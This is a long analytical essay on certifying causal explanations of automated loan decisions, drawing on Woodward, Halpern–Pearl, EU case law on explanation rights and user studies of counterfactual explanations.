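A search that stops early can still support a guarantee if it is exhaustive up to a stated size. A file with 100 yes/no entries has 100 single entries, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing them all takes 166,750 runs, or about 17 seconds at 10,000 files per second. The lender could then tell the applicant:

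> Apart from the causes listed here, no change to three or fewer of your entries would have changed our decision.

This is much weaker than complete certification, but it covers the causes that an applicant is most likely to care about. If race alone caused the refusal, the list must include it, whatever distance measure the bank chooses. The applicant with 20 flags would get an empty list and learn, correctly, that no three flags caused the refusal.

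The guarantee depends on how the search selected combinations. A beam search limited to three inputs may discard a pair before testing it with the third input that would have changed the output. To justify the letter, the lender has to test every combination of up to three inputs.

For a numeric input, the lender also has to cover every value the input could take. This is easy if the model is monotonic, for example if a higher income can only help. One run with the highest possible income then shows whether income alone could have changed the decision. If the model isn't monotonic, the lender has to try each value, use a solver that checks all the values at once, or limit the guarantee to the values it tried.

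### What does European law require?

The case of the Austrian mobile customer was about how much a company has to explain. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that assessed her credit, had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had counted her as unable to pay. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula and the value the firm had given her on each factor. To let her check these, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

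In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the claimant could demand "an exhaustive explanation", but its answer does not use the word "exhaustive". The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, giving the relevant information in a concise and intelligible form. It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A list of 184,756 groups would surely fail for the same reason, so the judgment does not require complete certification.

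One counterfactual may still not be enough, because the explanation has to let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and that they can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for it. If the company told Alex in a letter only about his income, he wouldn't know that the model had also used his race.

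The judges say that the court in Vienna could find counterfactual information sufficient, but they leave the decision to that court. A commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, calls giving such information a good method and cites Wachter and colleagues. However, the judges refer to varying the personal data taken into account, which is broader than identifying the single closest change.

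The judgment seems to require something between one counterfactual and a list of every cause. The company has to identify the personal data it used and explain how it used them, but it doesn't have to list every combination that would have changed the result. This might be more useful to Alex than a complete list. With narrow exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits basing fully automated decisions on specially protected data, including racial origin. If Alex learned that the model used his race, he would have a strong argument even before anyone showed that race had changed the result in his case.

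The bank might reply that the details of its model are a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the bank must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much Alex may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. If the authority also obtained access to the model, it could change only the race entry in Alex's file and run the model again. That one run would show whether a different race entry would have got him the loan.

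## Is it still causation if inputs depend on each other, or if a model is only mathematics?

The interventionist test changes some entries in a file and holds the rest at their actual values. One objection to applying it to models is that it ignores how a person's circumstances depend on each other. Income tends to rise with age and affects where someone can afford to live, so a person who had earned more might also have had a different address. Another objection is that a trained model is a mathematical function, and functions don't cause anything.

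### The file and the life behind it

Suppose the applicant in the top row of the refusal table had credit enquiries because they had recently moved and tried to borrow money to furnish the new flat. If they had not moved, they would have had only the default on file, with 4 points, and the lender would have approved. So the move caused the refusal by itself, but the entry for the move did not, because deleting only that entry would not have reversed the decision.

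Both answers are correct. One is about the applicant's life, and the other is about which entries made a difference inside the model. We can compare them by adding the link from the move to the enquiries and applying the modified version of Halpern and Pearl's definition again:

| | Entries only | With the link from move to enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Past default | cause | cause |
| Recent move | part of a cause | cause |
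| Recent enquiries | part of a cause | neither |

The enquiries are not part of the cause, because a cause has to be minimal. Undoing the move is enough to change the model's output, so the pair of move and enquiries includes an input that isn't needed.

Karimi sorts questions about AI systems along similar lines. "Why are most successful applicants male?" requires a causal model of the world, while a question about how a network weighs its inputs requires a causal model of the network. Baron's two guarantees are about the network, so they suit Alex, who wants to know whether the model used his race. Someone who wonders whether they were refused a loan because they moved house needs a causal model of the world.

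### Files that nobody could have

When we change one entry and hold the rest fixed, we can end up with a file that no real applicant would submit. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives a loan example with exact figures. The bank approves an application if

$$\text{income} + 5\times\text{savings} > 225{,}000$$

and a person's savings are their initial deposit plus three tenths of their income. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000. Their total is 200,000, so the bank refuses. If we hold the savings at 25,000, an income just over 100,000 would have been enough. But three tenths of 100,000 is already 30,000, so a person with that income and only 25,000 in savings would have needed an initial deposit of minus 5,000.

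Training fits a model to past cases, so nothing keeps its outputs sensible on unrealistic files that resemble none of them. Suppose a model refuses a 45-year-old who has worked for 25 years, but would approve the same applicant if the age were changed to 19. Age then passes the interventionist test. The causal claim is true of the model, but it may reflect only how the model happens to treat an impossible file. A dishonest lender could also build a model that uses race on realistic files and ignores it on unrealistic ones. An auditor who tested mostly unrealistic files could then miss the discrimination.

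The test allows an input to take any possible value, so a certifier has to decide what "possible" means. If it means any value the model accepts, the 19-year-old counts. If it means any value that could occur alongside the rest of the file, the certifier needs to know how the inputs depend on each other.

### Baron's replies

On Baron's reading, the objection is that Woodward's framework assumes statistically independent variables, but a model's inputs may depend on each other. One reply is to regroup the variables. If income and address can't vary separately, we combine them into a single test variable and change them together. Another is to intervene on several variables at once, which philosophers call a "fat-handed" intervention. Baron prefers regrouping because Woodward's definition does not clearly allow us to identify causes by fat-handed interventions.

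Regrouping leaves fewer ways to divide up the inputs. Baron admits that if every input depends on the others, the only division left is a single variable containing the whole file. In Baron's view, the test still works in that case, and every input is part of a cause.

Putting every input in one group works only in a limited sense, because the test then checks only whether any other file would have received the other output. Some file would, unless the model gives everyone the same output, so the test would list every question on the form as a cause for every applicant. It would count race as part of the cause for Alex, and also for an applicant whose lender's model ignored race.

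People could still learn something from the values, such as that every approved file showed an income above £45,000. But other entries would differ in those files too, and nobody could tell from the group alone which difference mattered.

Baron concedes more to the objection than necessary. Woodward requires the intervention to be unconnected to the other causes of the outcome, but allows the variables to be related in ordinary life. Medical trials rely on this. Sicker patients usually take higher doses, but a researcher who assigns doses by tossing a coin breaks that link and can find out what the drug does. Overwriting the income entry in an applicant's file likewise breaks its link with the address, so the correlation between the two among real applicants doesn't prevent a causal test.

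Regrouping is the right answer when some combinations of inputs are contradictory. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, studied a network with 20 yes/no inputs that flags households in the main US food-assistance program for review. One input records whether the household has an elderly member, another whether it has a disabled member, and a third whether it has either. The network would return an output even if the first were "yes" and the third "no", although those entries contradict each other. We can treat the three inputs as one variable and allow only the consistent combinations.

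Alternatively, we can count the code that fills in the third entry as part of the model. We then change only the first two entries, and the code computes the third. A certificate should state where the model begins, because the list of causes depends on it.

### Letting the changes spread

We can write down how the inputs affect each other and let a change in one spread to the others, instead of holding the others fixed. In Beckers's example, a higher income also raises savings, so an income just over 85,000 would have been enough. Savings would then have been about 28,000.

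The figure of 100,000 describes the bank's rule with savings held fixed, and the figure of 85,000 is better advice. But even the better advice can mislead. An applicant who hears only about income might decide that savings don't matter, spend some of them and be refused again. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to state which variables it holds fixed and which ones nobody may interfere with. The bank's letter might read:

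> We would have approved your application if your income had been just over 85,000, your initial deposit had been the same, and your savings had grown with your income as usual.

Letting every change spread can also hide a cause. In another of Beckers's examples, a company hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy objects to everyone who is religious, and Cindy objects to everyone who isn't. If a religious candidate had not been religious, Cindy would have objected instead of Billy, so the outcome doesn't depend on religion. Yet Billy rejected this candidate for being religious, and most people would call that unfair. Beckers's proposed definition of actual causation counts religion as a cause. So does the modified version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, because if we hold Cindy's verdict at "no objection" and make the candidate non-religious, Billy doesn't object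 either and the company hires the candidate.

Beckers also proves that these distinctions disappear if no input affects another, but thinks inputs are rarely independent in this sense, which limits the use of any advice that assumes they are.

### What does ignoring the links cost?

Strobel and colleagues measured how much the list of causes changes. They connected the inputs of neural networks with simple yes/no rules and wrote a program that finds every actual cause of a network's output under the modified definition. The program rules out many combinations at once by calculating the highest and lowest outputs they could produce. With a limit of three minutes per case, it finished every case with up to 28 variables, while checking combinations one by one was feasible only up to 20.

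In one example, a network uses five facts about a loan applicant to rate them as high risk. If we ignore the links between these facts, the minimal causes are the three possible pairs from low income, high expenses and unsecured exposure. If we include the links, low income is a cause on its own, because a high income would also have changed this applicant's expenses. The only other minimal cause is the pair of high expenses and unsecured exposure.

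The researchers then ran the program on randomly generated examples, once with the links and once without. Without them, it reported 59% more causes, which were on average 20% larger, and it found only a third of the causes that it found with the links. They checked each of the 15,776 sets that it reported without the links:

| What happened when the links were restored | Share of the sets |
|---|---|
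| The set was exactly an actual cause | 20.7% |
| The set changed the output but was larger than necessary | 74.3% |
| The set no longer changed the output ("spurious") | 5.0% |

For the food-assistance network, the median number of causes per household was 23 with the links and 50 without them, and 14.9% of the sets found without the links were spurious. These figures come from only 11 distinct household profiles. The network was also a weak predictor. Its accuracy was 62.8%, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 60.3%. Strobel and colleagues warn that a fuller set of rules or a better predictor could change the share of spurious sets.

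The word "spurious" is also too strong here. Under the researchers' definition, we may freeze any of the other variables at their actual values. If we freeze all of them, we get the file in which only the reported entries differ, which we already know changes the output.

Suppose an applicant has a default and recent enquiries but no recent move, which add up to 5 points. They made the enquiries to refinance their home, and without them they would have had to move. If we undo the enquiries and let the change spread, the file gains a move, the total stays at 5 points, and the lender still refuses. By the researchers' check, the enquiries would be a spurious cause. But the applicant didn't move, and if we hold that fact fixed, undoing the enquiries leaves 4 points and the lender approves. The move is a backup that never took effect, like Billy's rock in the bottle example, and the enquiries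 did cause the refusal.

This argument works for any valid counterfactual. However the inputs are linked, the set of entries that it changes contains at least one actual cause under the modified definition, since we can always freeze the rest. So counterfactual methods still largely pass the basic test, provided that we certify only the set as a whole. The exception is a set of entries tied together by definition, because freezing one of them may describe an impossible household. We can no longer certify individual members of a set, such as the top-row applicant's enquiries, which are idle once we add the link from the move.

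### When does a model's cause match a cause in the world?

So far the question has been what caused the model's output. People may also want to know what causes the thing that the model predicts, such as missed payments or a disease. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when an answer to one question can serve as an answer to the other. They switch a yes/no input on and off, hold the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the model's prediction over many cases. They prove that the average differs from zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the real outcome, if four conditions hold:

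- The patterns in the data match the real causal structure, with no dependence cancelled out by coincidence.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The data leave out no relevant variables.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

Their example of what can go wrong is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings, so the sales figure is a cause of the model's output. But ice cream sales don't cause drownings. Hot weather increases both, and the model has no input for the weather. The last condition matters for similar reasons. A model could predict a disease very well from the drug that patients take for it, and the drug input would pass the interventionist test, even though patients take the drug because they have the disease.

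In simulations with no hidden variables, the inputs the researchers identified agreed almost perfectly with the true direct causes. When they hid six direct causes that had no observed stand-in, agreement fell to 69–74%. The models' accuracy also fell, to 63–68%, which gives the user some warning.

However, high accuracy does not guarantee that the inputs with the largest effects on a model's output are direct causes of what it predicts. Cheng and colleagues trained two types of model on simulated car insurance data to predict the cost of damage to a car, and both were 98.6% accurate. In one, the six inputs with the largest effects all recorded direct causes of the cost, such as theft or the extent of the damage. In the other, the inputs with the fourth and fifth largest effects recorded the severity of the accident, which affects the cost only through other variables. An explanation could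 correctly identify the causes of either model's output, but only an explanation of the first model would be a good guide to the top causes of the cost.

A lender can rarely show that all four conditions hold, since it doesn't observe most of what makes people miss payments. But basic certification needs only the model and a file that someone can edit.

### Is a model only mathematics?

A mathematical function accepts any combination of inputs in its domain, even if the personal circumstances they describe depend on each other. However, its inputs may not cause its outputs. Squaring 3 gives 9, but nobody thinks that 3 causes 9. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a trained model's output likewise depends on its input without being caused by it.

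One of Buijsman's reasons comes from how machine learning works. Researchers use a mathematical procedure to fit a function to pairs of inputs and outputs, and mathematicians have proved that several classes of neural network can approximate very general kinds of functions. Buijsman thinks that when we ask why a model gave an output, we want to understand the function it approximates, and that we do this by studying the function rather than the machinery that calculates it.

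The other reason comes from the philosophy of software. The same program can run on many computers, so it can't be identical with what happens on any one of them. It also sets a standard that a computer may fail to meet if the code has a bug or the hardware is faulty. Several philosophers therefore treat software as an abstract artefact, a specification created for a purpose that physical machines can carry out. If a trained model is software, and software is a specification, then strictly speaking the model contains no causes.

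An obvious reply to the claim that a model is only mathematics is that running it is a physical process. Buijsman quotes Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who discuss a network for reading mammograms and argue that feeding in the image is a causal process, as are the operations in each layer that lead to the output. Buijsman agrees that these processes take place on the chip, but denies that they are what we want to explain.

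An applicant who asks why they were refused is surely asking about the running program. Suppose a faulty memory chip changes their risk points from 4 to 5 during the calculation, and the lender refuses them even though the function would have approved them. The right answer is that the computer malfunctioned, and no fact about the function would reveal that. Buijsman notes that the running program and the abstract system give the same answers only when there are no bugs or malfunctions, and takes this as a reason to distinguish the two. It is also a reason to think that the applicant is asking about the running program.

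The view is also awkward when applied to particular decisions. Suppose a clerk records a default by mistake and the lender refuses the application because of it. If the entry didn't cause the refusal, it is hard to see how the clerk's mistake did. Yet a court would accept that the mistake caused the refusal, and so would most philosophers, because the clerk's typing changed the state of a physical computer, which then produced the refusal.

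An income entry can cause a model's output even though the chip physically holds electrical charges, not incomes or defaults. The entry occupies some part of the computer's memory, and we can overwrite that part, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes. If it does, the entry meets Woodward's condition, and we don't need to describe the memory in terms of charges. Baron's definition of causal understanding also refers to a particular run of a model, which happens at a place and a time.

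Other questions about models do have purely mathematical answers. Buijsman discusses a theorem about risk scores for two groups with different rates of some condition, such as women and men where more women carry a disease. Except in special cases, any score must have at least one of three flaws: it is skewed for one group, it gives healthy people in one group higher scores on average than healthy people in the other, or it does the same for carriers. If an auditor asks why a lender's scores can't avoid all three flaws, the theorem answers the question, but editing anyone's file would not.

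### Dependence without causation

If Buijsman is right about single outputs too, we would need a way to say that an output depends on an input without implying that the input causes it.

Dependence is hard to make sense of in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman borrows a solution that Baron, Colyvan and Ripley developed in 2020. Like Lewis, they compare worlds by similarity, but they include impossible worlds in which mathematical truths fail. We seldom need impossible worlds for a trained model. The function already has a value for an income of £45,000, so we can find out what the output would have been by looking it up or running the program.

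Woodward's definition of an intervention also uses the word "cause". Buijsman removes the word and finds that each condition in the definition still makes sense for a model. When we consider a different input, that input no longer depends on anything outside the model. The change can affect the output only through the function, and we make sure that it is unrelated to the other inputs.

The remaining problem is to tell which way the explanation runs. If a model approves people exactly when they earn at least £45,000, we can work out the decision from the income, but we can also learn something about the income from the decision. Counterfactual methods make this worse, because they start from the output that someone wants and find the closest input that gives it. The approval doesn't explain the income, but "If you had been approved, your income would have been £45,000" then looks as good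 as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been approved."

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley answer that many inputs give the same output, so a change of output doesn't determine what the input would have been. Buijsman replies that it does once we choose a distance measure, since the closest input is then usually unique, and appeals instead to the order in which a program runs its instructions. The computer uses the input to work out the output. If someone altered the output while the program was running, the input would stay the same.

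This is a sensible answer, but it is in tension with the argument for treating models as mathematics. A function only pairs inputs with outputs. The order of steps comes only from an algorithm for computing it, and the claim about altering the output is about what would happen on a computer. Buijsman accepts that we can rely on the direction of causation in actual runs. Anyone who does so is already relying on causes, and may wonder why the explanation shouldn't mention them.

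In any case, little in the certification procedure would have to change, because the formula for the interventionist test doesn't include the concept of a cause. If a valid counterfactual changes a group of inputs, then the output depends on those inputs together, whether or not we call them a cause. If a method misses a cause on Baron's account, Buijsman's account would describe the same failure as missing a dependence. The lender would run the same checks, and its certificate would guarantee genuine information about dependence instead of causation.

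The bigger change would be to Baron's reason for wanting a certificate. His principle Understanding Why requires a true belief about a cause, so if model outputs have no causes, nobody could understand why a model refused them. A defender of Baron would have to widen the principle to include beliefs about what the output depends on, which is a natural change because the principle already needs an exception for mathematics. A guarantee that the output depended on his race entry would still give Alex the same reason to complain.

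## Does knowing a cause amount to understanding the decision?

The applicant in the top row of the refusal table learns from a certified explanation that their past default caused the refusal. This satisfies Baron's principle Understanding Why, but genuine understanding also includes being able to draw accurate conclusions about similar cases. We can test this ability by counting how many of the eight possible files the applicant could now predict the decision for correctly without seeing the table.

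The default is a yes/no entry, so "the default caused it" means that the lender would have approved the same file without the default. This tells the applicant the lender's decision on two files, the applicant's own and the one that differs from it only in the default. If the applicant also assumes that clearing an entry never turns an approval into a denial, they can infer that the lender would approve the three other files without a default, because those files have even fewer entries against them.

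| What the reader knows | Files settled | Files settled if clearing an entry never hurts |
|---|---|---|
| The default caused the refusal | 2 | 5 |
| Every minimal cause of the refusal | 5 | 8 |
| The points and the threshold | 8 | 8 |

The reader in the second row knows that the only minimal causes are the default by itself, and the move and enquiries together. That reader also knows that clearing only the move, or only the enquiries, would not have changed the decision. For this rule, knowing all the causes is therefore almost as good as knowing the rule itself, while knowing a single cause leaves most of the table undetermined.

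Most people would infer more from the explanation than strictly follows, and might naturally guess that the lender refuses everyone with a default and nobody else. This guess is right for seven of the eight files but wrong for the applicant who has a default and nothing else, because 4 points are not enough for a refusal. Someone who made this guess might talk a friend out of an application that would have succeeded, even though the explanation was true.

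### Causes and generalisations

Woodward's account of explanation asks for more than a cause. To explain why a variable $Y$ has the value $y$, we need the fact that $X$ has the value $x$, and also a generalisation $G$ that relates changes in $X$ to changes in $Y$. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give the right result for the actual value and for at least one other value that an intervention could produce:

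$$G(x)=y,\qquad G(x')=y'\neq y\ \text{ for some } x'$$

A generalisation does not explain an outcome unless it identifies a cause. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and Garcez (2021) repeat a well-known example about John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes them avoids pregnancy, so it follows that Jones will too, but the pills make no difference.

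The book chapter *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* discusses two attempts to apply Woodward's account to trained models, one by Watson and Floridi and one by Buijsman. In 2022 Buijsman used the example of a window broken by a baseball to show that a counterfactual alone can fail to explain an event. The window would have survived if the ball had been slower. It would also have survived if the Earth had been much more massive, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first. Both statements are true, but only the first seems to explain the breakage. Buijsman thinks this is because everyone can supply the rule behind the first, which is that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough.

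On this view, a counterfactual helps only if people can draw a reasonable generalisation from it, and they may not think of the right one. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual "If the shovel had been red, the label would have been correct" is valid, but it is baffling until someone suspects that the model labels pictures "banana" when they are mostly yellow.

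A complete list of a model's inputs and outputs would technically be a generalisation, but no one could use it. Buijsman prefers generalisations that cover more cases in more abstract terms. In Woodward's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. But abstraction can go too far. "Because it was red, or food, or a tickle on the chin" might cover every time the pigeon pecks, but it is a worse explanation because most of it has nothing to do with the card.

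The explanation "The lender refuses anyone with 5 or more points" does well by these standards. It is shorter than a list of the three refused files, and it lets the reader work out that the lender would still refuse only the top-row applicant if it raised the threshold to 6.

Knowing what caused a refusal doesn't tell applicants why a default counts four times as much as a recent move. Many people who ask why they were refused also want an explanation of that, one that makes the decision look sensible from the lender's side. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that such an explanation requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which a black-box model is not, and that what the methods offer is better described as causal explanation. Applicants who want the lender's reasons will have to ask the people who chose the model.

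### Is an equation better?

White and Garcez hold that a satisfactory explanation needs both counterfactuals and an equation that supports them. They imagine a Mr Jones who earns \$32,000 and learns that the bank would have given him a loan if he had earned \$35,000. He can't tell whether the model ignores every rise short of \$35,000, or whether \$34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't learn how much income matters compared with his age or education. They point out that no physicist would settle for a few statements like this instead of looking for the governing equation.

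Their own method, CLEAR, supplies one. Like LIME, it fits an equation to the model's outputs on altered copies of a person's data. It also searches for changes that alter the model's decision and reports the equation's error for each one. In one example, the model gave a person a 26% chance of earning more than \$50,000 a year. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 57%, whereas the equation predicted 61%.

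The 57% came from running the model, so the counterfactual is true. The equation is only approximately true, which is good enough for Woodward but not always for the basic guarantee. If the model had returned 48% and the equation 52%, a reader of the equation would have concluded that marriage changed the decision when it didn't. To avoid this, a lender could certify the counterfactuals and offer the equation separately as an estimate. With a points system, the problem doesn't arise because the lender can publish the exact rule.

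White and Garcez's complaint is also weaker for yes/no entries. A default has only two possible values, so the actual refusal and one counterfactual fully show how the decision varies with the default while the rest of the file stays the same. That already meets Woodward's minimum, but the applicant doesn't learn how the default would matter in a different file.

People often don't need to understand the whole decision. One true counterfactual is enough for an applicant who wants to dispute a mistaken default, or for Alex if it shows that his race made the difference. White and Garcez accept that a bank customer may want to know only which features had the most impact, while a data scientist may want the whole equation. A counterfactual is less useful to Mr Jones if he is planning ahead, because it was about his file on the day he applied. By the time he earns \$35,000, he will be older and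 may have new debts.

### Do explanations help people predict decisions?

If understanding includes the ability to draw accurate conclusions, psychologists can test for it by asking people to predict what a system will decide. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) did this in *Features of Explainability* with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five facts: units drunk, drinking time, body weight, gender and whether the person's stomach was full.

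Each participant judged 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. Some also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Others saw a matching causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help, and rated their satisfaction and their trust in the app on scales from 8 to 40.

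| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The researchers built each case by changing one fact until the app's decision flipped. Every fact named in a causal explanation was therefore a single-variable cause, and the explanation would have passed the basic test. So the experiment comes close to measuring what a certified cause is worth to the person who receives it, and the answer is very little. The causal group did not do significantly better than people who had learned only the outcome. The counterfactual group did, but its advantage came to fewer than two extra correct answers in every 40. (All three groups saw the right answers in the first part, which may have left the explanations less to add.)

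The thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) reports this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals improve slightly on causal explanations. In the experiment with 127 people, the ranking of counterfactual first, causal second and no explanation last appeared as a reliable trend, but the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations was small enough to be due to chance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants, treats this ranking as settled and uses it as the human result that the models should reproduce.

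In a 2023 follow-up, Byrne and a colleague gave 177 people 16 explained cases from either the drink-driving app or an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical cases were the drink-driving cases with new labels, so that "units of alcohol" became "pH". People then predicted the decisions in 16 new cases. The type of explanation they had read, counterfactual or causal, made no difference to their accuracy. Familiarity made a large difference, with 66% of predictions correct for alcohol and 56% for chemicals.

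In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that each new case described them and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals made more accurate decisions overall, but only because of the cases with good outcomes. When the outcome was bad, causal explanations worked better. The researchers suggest that an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome. Causal wording such as "We refused you because of your default" mentions it, so it may suit refused applicants better, although the participants in these experiments were not applying for loans.

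They also ran two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, in which the apps gave wrong decisions and wrong explanations. People found these less helpful when the subject was alcohol than when it was chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice the errors. Most applicants know as little about credit scoring as about chemical safety, so they can't count on spotting a false explanation.

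### Would a more general explanation help?

The view that understanding requires a generalisation suggests people should do better with explanations that cover more cases. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested something close to this with 236 people and an AI system that estimated house prices. One group saw no explanations, a second saw feature-importance scores, a third saw ordinary counterfactuals with a single new value for each feature, and a fourth saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values.

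When people saw the AI's price for a house and estimated the true price, only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanations. The improvement with ordinary counterfactuals was not quite significant ($p=0.079$), and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Röber and colleagues take the result as evidence that ranges improve people's understanding of the model. But the task measured how well people estimated real house prices with the AI's answer in view. People who saw ranges may have done better because they deferred more to the AI, which was generally more accurate than they were. They also chose to rely on it more often in a later task.

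A second task was a better test of understanding. People saw only the facts about a house and had to predict what the AI would say. No kind of explanation improved their predictions.

Full rules have a mixed record too. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who could see a system's rules predicted its decisions very accurately, but did worse when they had to say whether a change to the input would alter the result. And in Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, answered questions about four kinds of explanation of a disease-risk model. Here are the shares who correctly judged a statement that the explanation did settle:

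| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction varies with two inputs | 85% |
| Feature-importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The whole model, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

The questions differed from one explanation to the next, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, half the people who had the entire model in front of them couldn't answer a question about it, which counts against sending applicants an equation. The chart that did best is also a generalisation in Woodward's sense, since it shows how the output changes across a range of values for two inputs. Perhaps people need a generalisation in a form they can read at a glance.

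### Does satisfaction track accuracy?

In the drink-driving experiment, knowing a cause did not amount to understanding the decision. People who read counterfactuals were much more satisfied than people who read causal explanations, and trusted the app more, but their predictions were not significantly better. The causal group gave lower average ratings than people who received no explanation, though those differences could be due to chance. A lender that relied on customer surveys might decide that giving no explanation is better than naming a true cause.

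In Byrne's follow-up, 177 people also rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted equally well after either. Warren and colleagues describe a more worrying result from an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app. People who read rules that included a contrast said they understood the system better, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

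People can also understand more than they feel they do. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals made people's predictions more accurate without reliably making them more confident. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) warns that users' preferences may not predict their performance. Ratings can therefore be too high or too low, which makes them poor evidence of the genuine understanding that Baron distinguishes from the feeling of understanding.

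That is a problem for the most direct attempt to test Baron's ideas on people. The Australian Research Council funds the project, which Baron leads with the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg. The researchers aim to build explanations based on Woodward's account and compare them with ordinary counterfactuals. According to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*, participants recruited online will rate explanations for helpfulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and understandability. No results appear to be public yet.

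All four ratings measure how an explanation seems to its reader. Interventionist explanations might score badly and still be the ones that give people true beliefs, just as Warren's causal explanations were true but unpopular. A good score would be equally hard to interpret. The project could learn much more by also asking people to predict the model's decisions on new files.

### Do people think each input mattered alone?

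Suppose the letter correctly tells the top-row applicant that the lender would have approved them without the recent move and the recent enquiries. If they conclude that removing the move alone would have been enough, they are wrong. A certificate that covers only the two factors together would confirm that the letter is accurate, but it would not prevent this misunderstanding.

The experiments with the drink-driving and chemical apps can't show how often this happens, because each explanation named only one input. No published experiment seems to have tested it directly, but Xuan and colleagues come close. They used counterfactuals that changed two inputs at once. For example, they told people that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30 would have put them at low risk. Participants then judged a statement about how important those two inputs were. The right answer was that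 nobody could tell from the explanation, and only 39% gave it. Guessing among the three answers would have produced about 33%.

People misread the other three kinds of explanation even more often. Across all four kinds, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognized that the explanation did not settle the question.

Believing that glucose was important is a different mistake from believing that glucose alone would have been enough. A reader could think both inputs were very important because both had to change. But the result shows that most people infer more from a two-input counterfactual than it supports, so it would be rash to assume they avoid the second mistake.

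A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could show people the letter about the move and the enquiries, and ask whether the lender would have approved the application if only the move had been cleared. The right answer is that the letter doesn't settle it. A second group could read a version with one more sentence:

> Both entries would have had to change. Clearing only one of them would not have been enough.

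The extra sentence is true for the top-row applicant. Before using it in anyone else's letter, the lender would have to run the model with each change made alone.
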